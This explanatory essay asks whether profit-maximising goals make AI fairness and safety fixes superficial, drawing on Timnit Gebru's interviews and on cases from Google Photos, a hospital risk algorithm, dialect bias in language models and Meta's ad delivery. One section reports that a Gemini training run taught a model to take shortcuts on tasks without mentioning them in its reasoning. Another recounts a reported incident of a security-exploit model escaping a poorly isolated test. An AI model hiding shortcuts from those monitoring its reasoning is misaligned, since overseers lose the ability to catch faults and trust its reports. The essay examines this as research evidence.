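# Whether profit-maximising goals in AI companies make fairness and safety fixes superficial

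## Gebru's claim and the industry view she rejected

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and helped lead Google's AI ethics research team until December 2020. In a September 2021 interview with the journalist Dina Bass for Bloomberg Businessweek, titled *AI THAT WORKS FOR EVERYONE* (Bass, 2021), Gebru argued that if the goal of AI is to make as much money as possible for a company like Google or Amazon, any attempt to make it fairer will be "just a Band-Aid". She also rejected as indefensible a view she attributed to the industry, that nobody can promise its products are safe because they are automated and too large for anyone to check everything.

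A fairness fix is a change meant to stop a system from treating some social groups worse than others. In 2018 Gebru co-wrote a study of facial recognition software. According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, the software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time and made almost no mistakes on white men. Retraining it on more photographs of dark-skinned women until the error rates were close would be a fairness fix. A safety measure is a change meant to reduce the harm a product does to its users or to other people, such as a warning in a translation app that a sentence may be mistranslated. The dispute is about how much harm remains after a company makes such changes, and why.

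### Gebru at Google

Gebru, who is Eritrean, fled Ethiopia in her teens during its war with Eritrea. She earned a doctorate at Stanford and co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field. Google hired her in 2018 to help keep its AI products from perpetuating racism and other inequalities, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI’s Problems*.

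Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team, which nearly fell apart in Gebru's first months but had grown to about twelve people by the end of 2020. The team published research and advised other parts of Google, which sent it more requests than it could comfortably handle. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the team wanted to shape products early and struggled "to not always be in the middle of a fire". Some senior people in Google's cloud business involved the team in their work, but she said some vice-presidents did not respect its expertise at all.

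One of those requests led to the paper that ended her job. Colleagues wanted to know what to consider when building large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Gebru told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask for a paper she could pass on. The two then wrote one with several colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the electricity and money that training consumes, collections of text too large to audit for racist and sexist language, research effort drawn away from other approaches, and fluent output that misleads readers. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and pointed out Google's commercial stake in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). One such model, BERT, already powered the company's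 search engine, its main source of revenue.

In November 2020 managers ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and to what, and wrote a six-page reply to the feedback she could gather. Fortune (2020) reported that she then told a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, that she would resign after a transition period if the company did not address her concerns. According to The Next Web, she said she would "work on a last date". She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "there is zero accountability". In a reply quoted by Business Insider, Google said it could not agree to her terms and was accepting her resignation "immediately, effective today". It gave her email to the list as the reason for not waiting.

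Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the company's position in an email that Platformer published in full. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks, and that they had ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. They did mention several such efforts in the draft, which had 128 references, but judged them insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

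Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. They agree on most of the correspondence but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave, on a date still to be settled, amounts to a resignation. Gebru did raise the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and cited a different email as its reason for acting quickly, so "resigned" is an odd word for what happened.

The episode is weaker evidence about profit than it may look. Google did stop its own researchers from publishing criticism of a technology it made money from. But neither Dean's email nor Gebru's message to colleagues mentions revenue, and both are partly about a long quarrel over how Google treated women and minorities. When an interviewer asked Gebru two weeks later whether the paper had caused it all, she said she did not think "the end result was just about this paper". In her online profile, she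 still says Google fired her both for writing about language models and for complaining about discrimination at work.

### The 2021 interview

Bass first asked what people could do right now to make AI less likely to disadvantage Black Americans and other groups, in anything from mortgage lending to criminal sentencing. Gebru named a legal baseline rather than a technical remedy: labour protection, anti-discrimination law and whistleblower protection, which stops employers from punishing staff who report wrongdoing. Without these, she said, any effort was "fundamentally going to be superficial", because the company would come down hard on anyone who pushed even a little. She added that the people who push most come from communities that have already felt the harm.

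Bass then asked how AI needed to be rethought in the long term, and Gebru talked about its goals. If the aim is "to make maximum money for Google or Amazon", she said, then "no matter what we do it's going to be just a Band-Aid".

Gebru makes two claims, which blame separate causes. She calls reform "superficial" when the company can punish whoever asks for it. She calls it a "Band-Aid" when the company has a profit-maximising goal, meaning that it aims to earn as much as possible for its owners and pursues other aims only as far as they serve that one. Either cause could operate without the other. A charity could sack a researcher over an awkward paper, and a company with excellent whistleblower rules could listen to its researchers but leave the product unchanged because the repair would cost too much. A labour law would protect the researchers in both places but would not change the budget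 for repairs.

Gebru often makes the two arguments together. In December 2020 she spoke to MIT Technology Review about what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, research that covers up a problem and changes nothing. She blamed the lack of protection for researchers and also the people in power, who had "no incentive whatsoever" to change anything. She concluded that ethics researchers needed legal protection and outside oversight of their employers, not that companies should employ none. In *Ex-Google researcher*, she repeated the labour argument to Brown, saying that AI research is expensive and rich companies do much of it, so they can censor or impede results that make them look bad.

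Gebru's account of Google also includes a case that is hard to explain with a strict version of the incentive argument. Women made up 39% of the hires of her manager, Samy Bengio, compared with about 14% for the research organisation as a whole. She says he had no incentive to do this and got into trouble for defending her team. Hiring differs from product safety, so the case is limited evidence, but the incentives at Google evidently influenced people without determining what each of them would do.

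Gebru's phrase "no matter what we do" makes most sense as a claim about what a company will do voluntarily, and what its staff can get it to do, while its goal is to maximise profit and nobody outside makes harm expensive. On that reading, a strong enough law could still force a real fix from a company that cares only about money. She cannot have meant the phrase literally, which would rule out regulation too, because much of the rest of the interview argues for regulation. She said that companies "need to be forced" to stop selling unsafe products, and pointed out that nobody excuses a car maker because it sells millions of cars. She wanted government agencies to investigate and audit AI companies, and binding standards for any use of AI in high-stakes settings. Her example of a use that should not happen was officials relying on Google Translate to vet refugees.

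When Bass asked about technology companies that sell AI to the Pentagon and immigration authorities, Gebru said that people had to refuse and put their effort into climate change, health and food security. She said she wanted to set up an independent research group entirely because of her time at Google, and that at any other large technology company she would be "muzzled in one way or another". Labour organising and groups like Black in AI gave her hope, though she thought companies "would rather fire people like me" than change even slightly.

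### The view from scale

Nobody from the industry speaks in the interview. Gebru imitates the industry view herself, calling it an "assumption in the industry". In her imitation, everything is automated and happens at scale, so "we obviously can't guarantee safety". Nobody could moderate everything people write on social media, so a company can either flag users' posts as unsafe more or less at random or put up with all sorts of misinformation, and people shouldn't expect anything else.

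Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, advertisements or chatbot outputs to remove, limit or leave alone. People do some of this work by hand. On the outskirts of Nairobi, roughly 200 subcontracted workers were reviewing violent videos for Meta, Facebook's owner, for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). Both people and software can mistake a harmless item for a harmful one (a false positive) or a harmful item for a harmless one (a false negative). In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew, and he was soon arrested. That was a failure of translation rather than moderation, but it is the same type of error as a false positive. A filter that lets through a post recommending bleach as a cure for covid makes a false negative. The choice in Gebru's imitation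 is between these two errors, because a stricter filter removes more harmless posts and a laxer one leaves up more harmful ones.

Gebru's imaginary executive says that at this size some errors will get through whatever the company does, and concludes that nobody should hold the company responsible. Gebru disputes the conclusion, saying that companies act as though they can make as much money as they like "from products that are extremely unsafe". She does not claim in the interview that anyone could moderate everything correctly.

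The imitation is also hostile, so it would be unfair to treat it as the best case for the view. The technology writer Mike Masnick accepts the fact but rejects the conclusion. He argues that nobody can moderate well at scale, but that platforms should keep trying to do better. Someone could agree with Masnick about what is possible and with Gebru about who should be held responsible for the errors.

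### Gebru's position in 2026

After Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent organisation that works with the communities its research concerns. She has continued to criticise the influence of money on AI, which she compared to a "gold rush" in 2023 (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*). In *Timnit Gebru*, a June 2026 interview in Scientific American, she said that in American science "the incentive needs to be decoupled from corporations or the military" and that the funding had to come from somewhere else. She called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy", and complained that researchers neglect basics such as keeping training data out of their tests. These criticisms apply her 2021 argument about goals to research as well as products. She offered as a better model Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that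 builds tools for reviving languages with a small budget and its own small computing cluster.

By the autumn, executives at the leading AI companies were warning that their systems might threaten humanity. On 29 September, several of them signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026). Gebru told the Chinese news site The Paper that she thought the signing was closer to a performance (澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, 2026). She said the companies wanted self-regulation, and talk of runaway models helped them get it. The United States already had mechanisms for holding companies responsible, she argued, but Trump had given these companies the privilege of policing themselves.

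Gebru's main example was an incident that the press named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By her account, OpenAI's researchers trained a model to exploit security flaws, tested it without isolating it properly from the internet, and then let the public hear that a superpowerful AI had got loose. She would rather people asked why the testers had not secured the test. She similarly worries that if a chatbot tells a child something dangerous, the company may blame the chatbot. The excuse she heard in 2021 was that the product was too big to police, and in 2026 it is that the model was too powerful to control. In her view, both excuses shift the blame from a company's decisions to its technology.

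Gebru was also sceptical of outside checks. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but she doubted that they would be independent if they shared funders, ideas and friends with the people they were evaluating. She gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example.

It is harder to say how much of this she attributes to profit. In a podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she linked the talk of extinction to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they wanted. She then said that the companies were using the same talk "as an excuse not to IPO". If the talk can help a company either list or postpone listing, it is hard to think of anything the companies could have done that would count against her explanation. She also told 澎湃新闻 that the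 beliefs inside these companies resemble a secular religion. If she is right, money is not their only goal, and a company might adopt a weak safety measure out of sincere conviction.

### Three questions

Suppose that Facebook's engineers had responded to the mistranslated "good morning" by adding a rule for that one phrase. The fix would be superficial if the software kept mistranslating other everyday Arabic phrases, because the rule would have removed one error without fixing its cause.

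It is unclear whether profit caused that. Managers may have turned down a better fix because translation between Arabic and Hebrew brought in little advertising money. Or the engineers may have been in a hurry and not known enough Arabic to see the wider fault, in which case a non-profit with the same staff would have done the same.

If no translation system in 2017 could handle the man's dialect, good intentions would not have produced one that could. Facebook could still have switched the feature off for that pair of languages. Gebru takes that option seriously, and told her Stanford audience in 2022 that people who see something harmful "should be able to say no" to it. Whether switching the feature off counts as a better fix depends on what the people who rely on the translations would lose. A profit goal can influence that decision even when it doesn't affect how good the software could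 be.

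## What makes a fairness or safety fix superficial

A superficial fix is a change that removes the visible sign of a harm and leaves its cause, or most of the harm, in place. Gebru's "Band-Aid" is a fix of this kind. A rule that corrected one mistranslated Arabic phrase would clearly qualify, but most real fixes are harder to judge, because people outside a company can often see the sign of a harm and seldom its cause. Four questions help:

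- Does the fix act on the cause of the harm, or on a symptom?
- Does the harm fall when somebody measures it, or has the company only dealt with the cases that reached the press?
- Does the fix last once it starts to cost the company something?
- Could the company withdraw it without anyone outside noticing?

The answers won't always agree. Switching off Facebook's translations from Arabic to Hebrew, for example, would have treated a symptom but still ended the dangerous errors. So a good measurement of the harm should usually count for more than the other answers. Often there isn't one, and then it is reasonable to look at the cause, since a harm will probably come back in another form if its cause remains. Cost and secrecy matter because a repair that works today is worth less if the company can quietly drop it next year.

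A partial fix reduces the harm but does not end it. Suppose a translation app makes 1,000 dangerous mistranslations a month, and newspapers have written about five of them. Cutting the total to 300 would be a partial fix, while correcting only those five would be superficial, even if it did more for the company's reputation. The sign of a superficial fix is that the visible cases fall by a larger share than the total harm.

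Calling a fix "for show" is a claim about motive. An engineer can sincerely make a superficial fix, and a fix made for publicity may still work. Motive is hard to establish without internal documents, such as those on Meta's scam advertising, but outsiders can sometimes measure whether a fix is superficial.

### Google Photos

In 2015, soon after Google Photos was released, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that the app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In a WIRED report kept in the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had responded by censoring "gorilla" from searches and tags, and that it was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". When WIRED searched for "Black man" and "black woman", the app returned black-and-white photographs of people of any race. A search for "African american" returned a photograph of a grazing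 antelope.

Eight years after Alciné's discovery, reporters tested the app again for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They used 44 images, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Google has since built its Gemini models into the app's search. In March 2026, after complaints, it promised a switch to bring back the classic version, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The 2023 test may no longer describe the app.

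Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said that the company had trained it on too few photographs of Black people. Blocking the word "gorilla" entirely stopped the app from insulting people with that word, but it did not add the missing photographs. If the harm is that the software recognises dark-skinned people less well than others, the block did not reduce it.

Google may well have improved its training photographs in the meantime, but the block makes this hard to check, because outsiders can't see whether the software would still make the mistake if Google let it use the word "gorilla". The block also cost Google very little, since few people need to search their pictures for gorillas. That it lasted at least eight years is therefore weak evidence of what Google would do if a fix were expensive.

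I doubt that profit is needed to explain it.

A charity running the same app would also have had to choose between a missing label that bothers hardly anyone and a small chance of repeating a vicious insult. The block was a sensible precaution, but it did not repair the software.

### Changing what a health algorithm predicts

American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that these tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to one of them and could see its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

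"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score above the 97th percentile for a programme that provided extra care. Black patients at that score were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

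The software did not use race as an input. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's cost in the following year, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. But a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when they have insurance, and many Black patients have reason to distrust the health system. Software that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally ill white one. Leaving race out of the inputs did not remove this bias, even though it looks like a fairness measure.

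To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new versions of the software on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each version placed in the top 3% for risk.

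| What the software predicts | Share of all costs from the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Another version, which predicted a combination of health and cost, reduced the bias by 84%, according to Michael Walter of the trade site HealthExec. The researchers later worked on the algorithm without pay.

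This fix addresses the cause of the bias inside the software, but it is partial because it doesn't change why hospitals spend less on Black patients. The figures come from past records, so they show who would have been selected but not whether anyone became healthier. The fix is also less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, since the patients it selects account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. A hospital or developer could go back to predicting cost without telling anyone, and few outsiders get the data that would reveal it.

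The hospital already had a human safeguard, in which doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among people with similar scores. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk, the figure would have been 26.9%. Human review corrected a little of the bias, but much less than changing the target would have.

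A concern with money can bias a system even when nobody is trying to maximise profit. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built and used tools that, like commercial ones, predicted healthcare costs to measure how sick patients were. Insurance records make cost easy to measure, and public bodies have budgets too.

Some critics would ask for more than a better target. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2020 comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who support technical fixes but warn that some of them "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". In their example, a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems of policing untouched. By that standard even the 84% reduction is modest. But calling the reduction superficial would group it with Google's blocked word,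 even though it would send help to many sick people who were not getting that help.

### Open and hidden prejudice in language models

Companies train language models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. One aim is to stop the model from producing racist text.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also changed a model's judgements when nobody mentioned race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its partner began "I am so happy when I wake up". For each tweet, they measured how likely a model was to describe the writer as intelligent, lazy, aggressive and so on. They tested twelve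 versions of five models, and also used a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match across the two dialects.

When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant", but they associated African American English with words like "lazy". In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

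Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the models' descriptions from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Descriptions of African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while the hidden associations with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback. But the results fit the researchers' explanation that common sets of feedback examples did not teach models to treat the two dialects equally, and that developers tested only for open racism.

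Human feedback removed insults from the model's answers to questions about Black people, which is a real improvement for a chatbot. The fix is superficial for an employer who uses the same model to sort job applications, and perhaps worse than superficial, because the polite answers make the model look safe for that use.

More recent experiments support this. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits, from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard English versions better scores on almost every trait, though most of the gaps were small or moderate. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions together, which is closer to how an employer compares candidates. For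 DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger.

When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect they were reading, the side-by-side results often got worse. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more positive when race was stated openly, but Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race without thinking of dialect.

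Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by training Llama to give each tweet in African American English the score it had already given the standard version. This reduced the average gap on about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side comparisons it reduced the gap on four traits and increased it on eight. A developer who ran only the separate ratings could have reported that the fix worked. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may perform differently.

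Fairness fixes are difficult partly because bias can enter at several stages. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) collects evidence that the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, also tend to give lower scores to answers in the dialect. Adding a few polite answers at the end of training fixes neither problem.

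None of this requires a profit motive. Developers who had not noticed the bias could not have chosen profit over fixing it. This defence is weaker for any company that has trained a model since 2024, when Hofmann and colleagues published a way to measure the bias.

### An accidental penalty at Google

A Google training run is a clearer example of a technical failure. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, in which a model passes the checks on a task without doing the task properly. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google accidentally penalised the written reasoning for shortcuts during this run.

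The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the penalty look very effective. Training had taught the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, which is easier to learn than not taking them.

Google had no commercial reason to want this, because its developers rely on the written reasoning to find faults and the penalty made that reasoning less useful. The company also published the figures as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A non-profit laboratory that made the same mistake could expect a similar result. The two figures are informative because Google measured the hidden shortcuts as well as the visible ones, a comparison that outsiders could not make with Google Photos.

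### How clicks skewed job and housing ads

Meta's advertising is a better example for studying the influence of profit, because the cause of the unfairness is closely tied to how the company makes money. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded people with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook banned some of these options. In a later legal settlement, it agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender, and to restrict targeting by location.

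Those changes dealt with what advertisers could choose. After an advertiser has described its audience, though, Facebook still decides which members of that audience will see the ad. Each time there is a free space on someone's screen, the company's software runs an auction between the ads that could fill it. It ranks each ad by this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

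The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a timber company bids $2 per click on a job ad, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. Against a rival ad worth 4 cents for everybody, it wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No woman sees the job ad, even though nobody has excluded women and one in a hundred would have clicked.

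Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that something like this happens on the real platform. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads and gave competing versions the same target audience. When they asked Facebook to optimise for clicks, their ads for timber jobs reached an audience that was as much as 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

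The team also tested whether users caused this by clicking on some ads and ignoring others. They made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but Facebook's software could read the picture. The software still delivered the ads differently, so at least part of the skew came from automatic predictions made from the start of an ad's run.

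Budget also affected who saw an ad. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, apparently because other advertisers bid more for women and a low-budget ad loses those auctions. The team tested its own ads, some of them designed to be stereotypical, so the results do not show how skewed the average job ad was. They do explain why removing advertisers' targeting options was not enough, since Facebook's delivery system was still running. When the US housing department sued Facebook over discrimination, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that this system played a role.

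### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and reports a test of it from outside the company.

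For each group, the system starts from an eligible ratio. This is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the target audience in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If an ad's eligible audience is half men and half women, and its views go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all views from women to men to match that audience. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

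While a housing ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the timber example, it might raise the bid for women from $2 to $5, which would make the ad worth 5 cents and beat the 4-cent rival. The software would still predict that women are less likely to click, so the system counteracts the cause of the skew without removing it.

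The settlement required Meta to keep the variance by gender at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race at or below 10% for 81% of them. Meta also chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover.

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads for things like golf, hair products, university courses and insurance. The two ads in a pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad to turn the system on. They could not use real housing ads and leave the label off one, because Meta might have rejected it. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20.

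In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction, since 15 of its 18 pairs were under 5% even without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, which makes those ads more likely to look close to the target. But the change was large enough to see without the estimate. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

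#### Who paid for it

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it. This is called levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses, while the other group gains nothing. A Black family looking for a flat doesn't benefit when fewer white families see the ad.

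Meta seems to have paid little beyond the cost of building and running the system. An advertiser that spends its whole $20 pays Meta the same amount with or without the system, but reaches a smaller audience with it. Advertisers could not easily object, because Meta does not tell them when it has adjusted their bids or what the adjustment cost.

The loss was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Most advertisers could not do this themselves because they don't know their audience's race, but Meta already estimates race and offers tools that divide budgets automatically. The researchers do not present this as a finished solution, and equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers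 of views. But a simple alternative did better on the first attempt, so it is hard to argue that fairness required this loss.

#### Where the law stopped

The system did much less where the settlement did not apply. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again with a job label and with a credit label, on three audiences each. The people shown the ad were 55–60% Black, which was closer to the result without the system than to the result with the housing label. This was a single ad, so the finding needs repeating. But it fits Gebru's view that companies have to be forced to act. Meta had the technology and said it was using it, but the large effect appeared only where the company had legal targets to meet.

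The settlement also left room for a superficial fix. It counts views rather than people, so Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman and record perfect equality. It also counts every ad above the minimum size equally, so a company could meet the target while exempting its largest ads. The researchers illustrated this with about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes the spending. Exempting the largest 19% of those ads, as the target for race would allow, would exempt 79% of all views. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did either.

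For housing ads, the system is a partial fix. It substantially reduced racial skew, but at the expense of advertisers and the people who no longer saw their ads. For job and credit ads it looks close to superficial, because Meta could point to the same system while most of the skew remained. Meta could also weaken the voluntary part without missing any published target. Even for housing, the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, a consulting firm paid by Meta, works from summary figures that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs. It could confirm that Meta had met every target without learning that the ads were reaching fewer people.

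## Why a profit goal would lead to superficial fixes

Meta sharply reduced the racial skew of housing ads, where it had legal targets to meet, and seems to have done much less for job and credit ads. A company that cared only about money would behave this way, but so might one whose engineers had other work to finish first. Telling the two apart requires a clearer idea of what a profit goal is and what it would lead a company to do.

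### What counts as a profit goal

A profit-maximising company puts its owners' earnings ahead of every other aim, but companies with other goals can look similar from outside. A sales team with a revenue target may pursue customers who cost more to serve than they pay. A start-up that wants growth may give its product away, and one that is running out of cash mainly wants to survive until the next investment. A laboratory that wants to be first may release a model early even if waiting would earn more. Any of these goals can leave less time or money for safety work, so a rushed safety test is not in itself evidence that a company is maximising profit.

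Several AI companies have lost large sums. Elon Musk's xAI, which also owned the social network X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Social Media Today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly did not expect its first operating profit until the second quarter of 2026, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026).

Owners who want to maximise profit may accept losses now in the hope of much larger profits later. But almost any decision can be described as a long-term investment, so the claim that a company maximises profit is testable only if some decisions would count against it. A company that maximises profit would not knowingly give up money, over whatever period its owners plan for, to spare other people harm or to serve an owner's politics or pride.

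Gebru blames the beliefs inside AI companies as well as the profit motive. She said in 2023 that society needs "something better than just a profit motive", as Pringle reported, and she has also compared those beliefs to a secular religion. If managers sincerely believe that they must build a superhuman machine before somebody worse does, they may cut corners on today's product whether or not doing so is profitable.

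### What companies should maximise

In the best-known defence of the profit goal, *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should do what they want, which is usually "to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing them, which only governments should do. Friedman did not object to a sole owner running a business less profitably for a good cause.

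Friedman and Gebru disagree about whether companies should maximise profit, but they expect similar behaviour from companies that do. Friedman thought that much of what companies called social responsibility was ordinary self-interest, and described it as "hypocritical window dressing". He also thought governments, not executives, should deal with pollution, though he was far warier of government than Gebru is. But he thought companies had to compete "without deception or fraud", so both he and Gebru would object to a company that hid a known danger from its customers.

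In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that managers should serve the owners but deny that owners want only money. Many shareholders buy electric cars or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want their company to do the same.

Friedman could reply that the company should earn the money and let its owners give it away. This works for charity, where a donation does much the same good whoever makes it, but it works badly when the profit and the harm come from the same decision. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient not to sell the magazines. Many harms from AI are similar. For example, shareholders can't use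 their dividends to show a woman a job ad that Facebook's software didn't show her.

In their model, shareholders vote between a "dirty" policy, which harms other people, and a "clean" one, which doesn't. A shareholder votes for the clean policy if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage

where λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the shareholder gives to a dollar of damage to others. Suppose that a chatbot company would earn $100 million without a certain safeguard and $90 million with it, and that the safeguard would prevent $40 million of harm. Anyone with a λ above 0.25 would vote for it. A shareholder who never gets a vote may hold the shares quite happily, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for what they help to decide. A company can therefore put profit first even if most of its owners would rather it didn't.

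Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote would stop managers from pursuing pet causes, since owners who cared only about money would vote them down. But shareholders can change policy this way only if they have enough votes. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has two classes of shares that concentrate control with Musk and a few others, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. Some other AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns.

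### From profit to the Band-Aid

Gebru did not spell out in Bloomberg Businessweek why a profit goal would make every fix superficial. The most plausible version of the argument goes like this:

1. A profit-maximising company pays for safety only as long as doing so raises its profit.
2. Much of the harm from its products falls on other people, and the company does not pay for it.
3. Harms that outsiders can see cost the company more than harms they can't.
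4. So the company spends too little on safety, and spends most of it on the harms that show.

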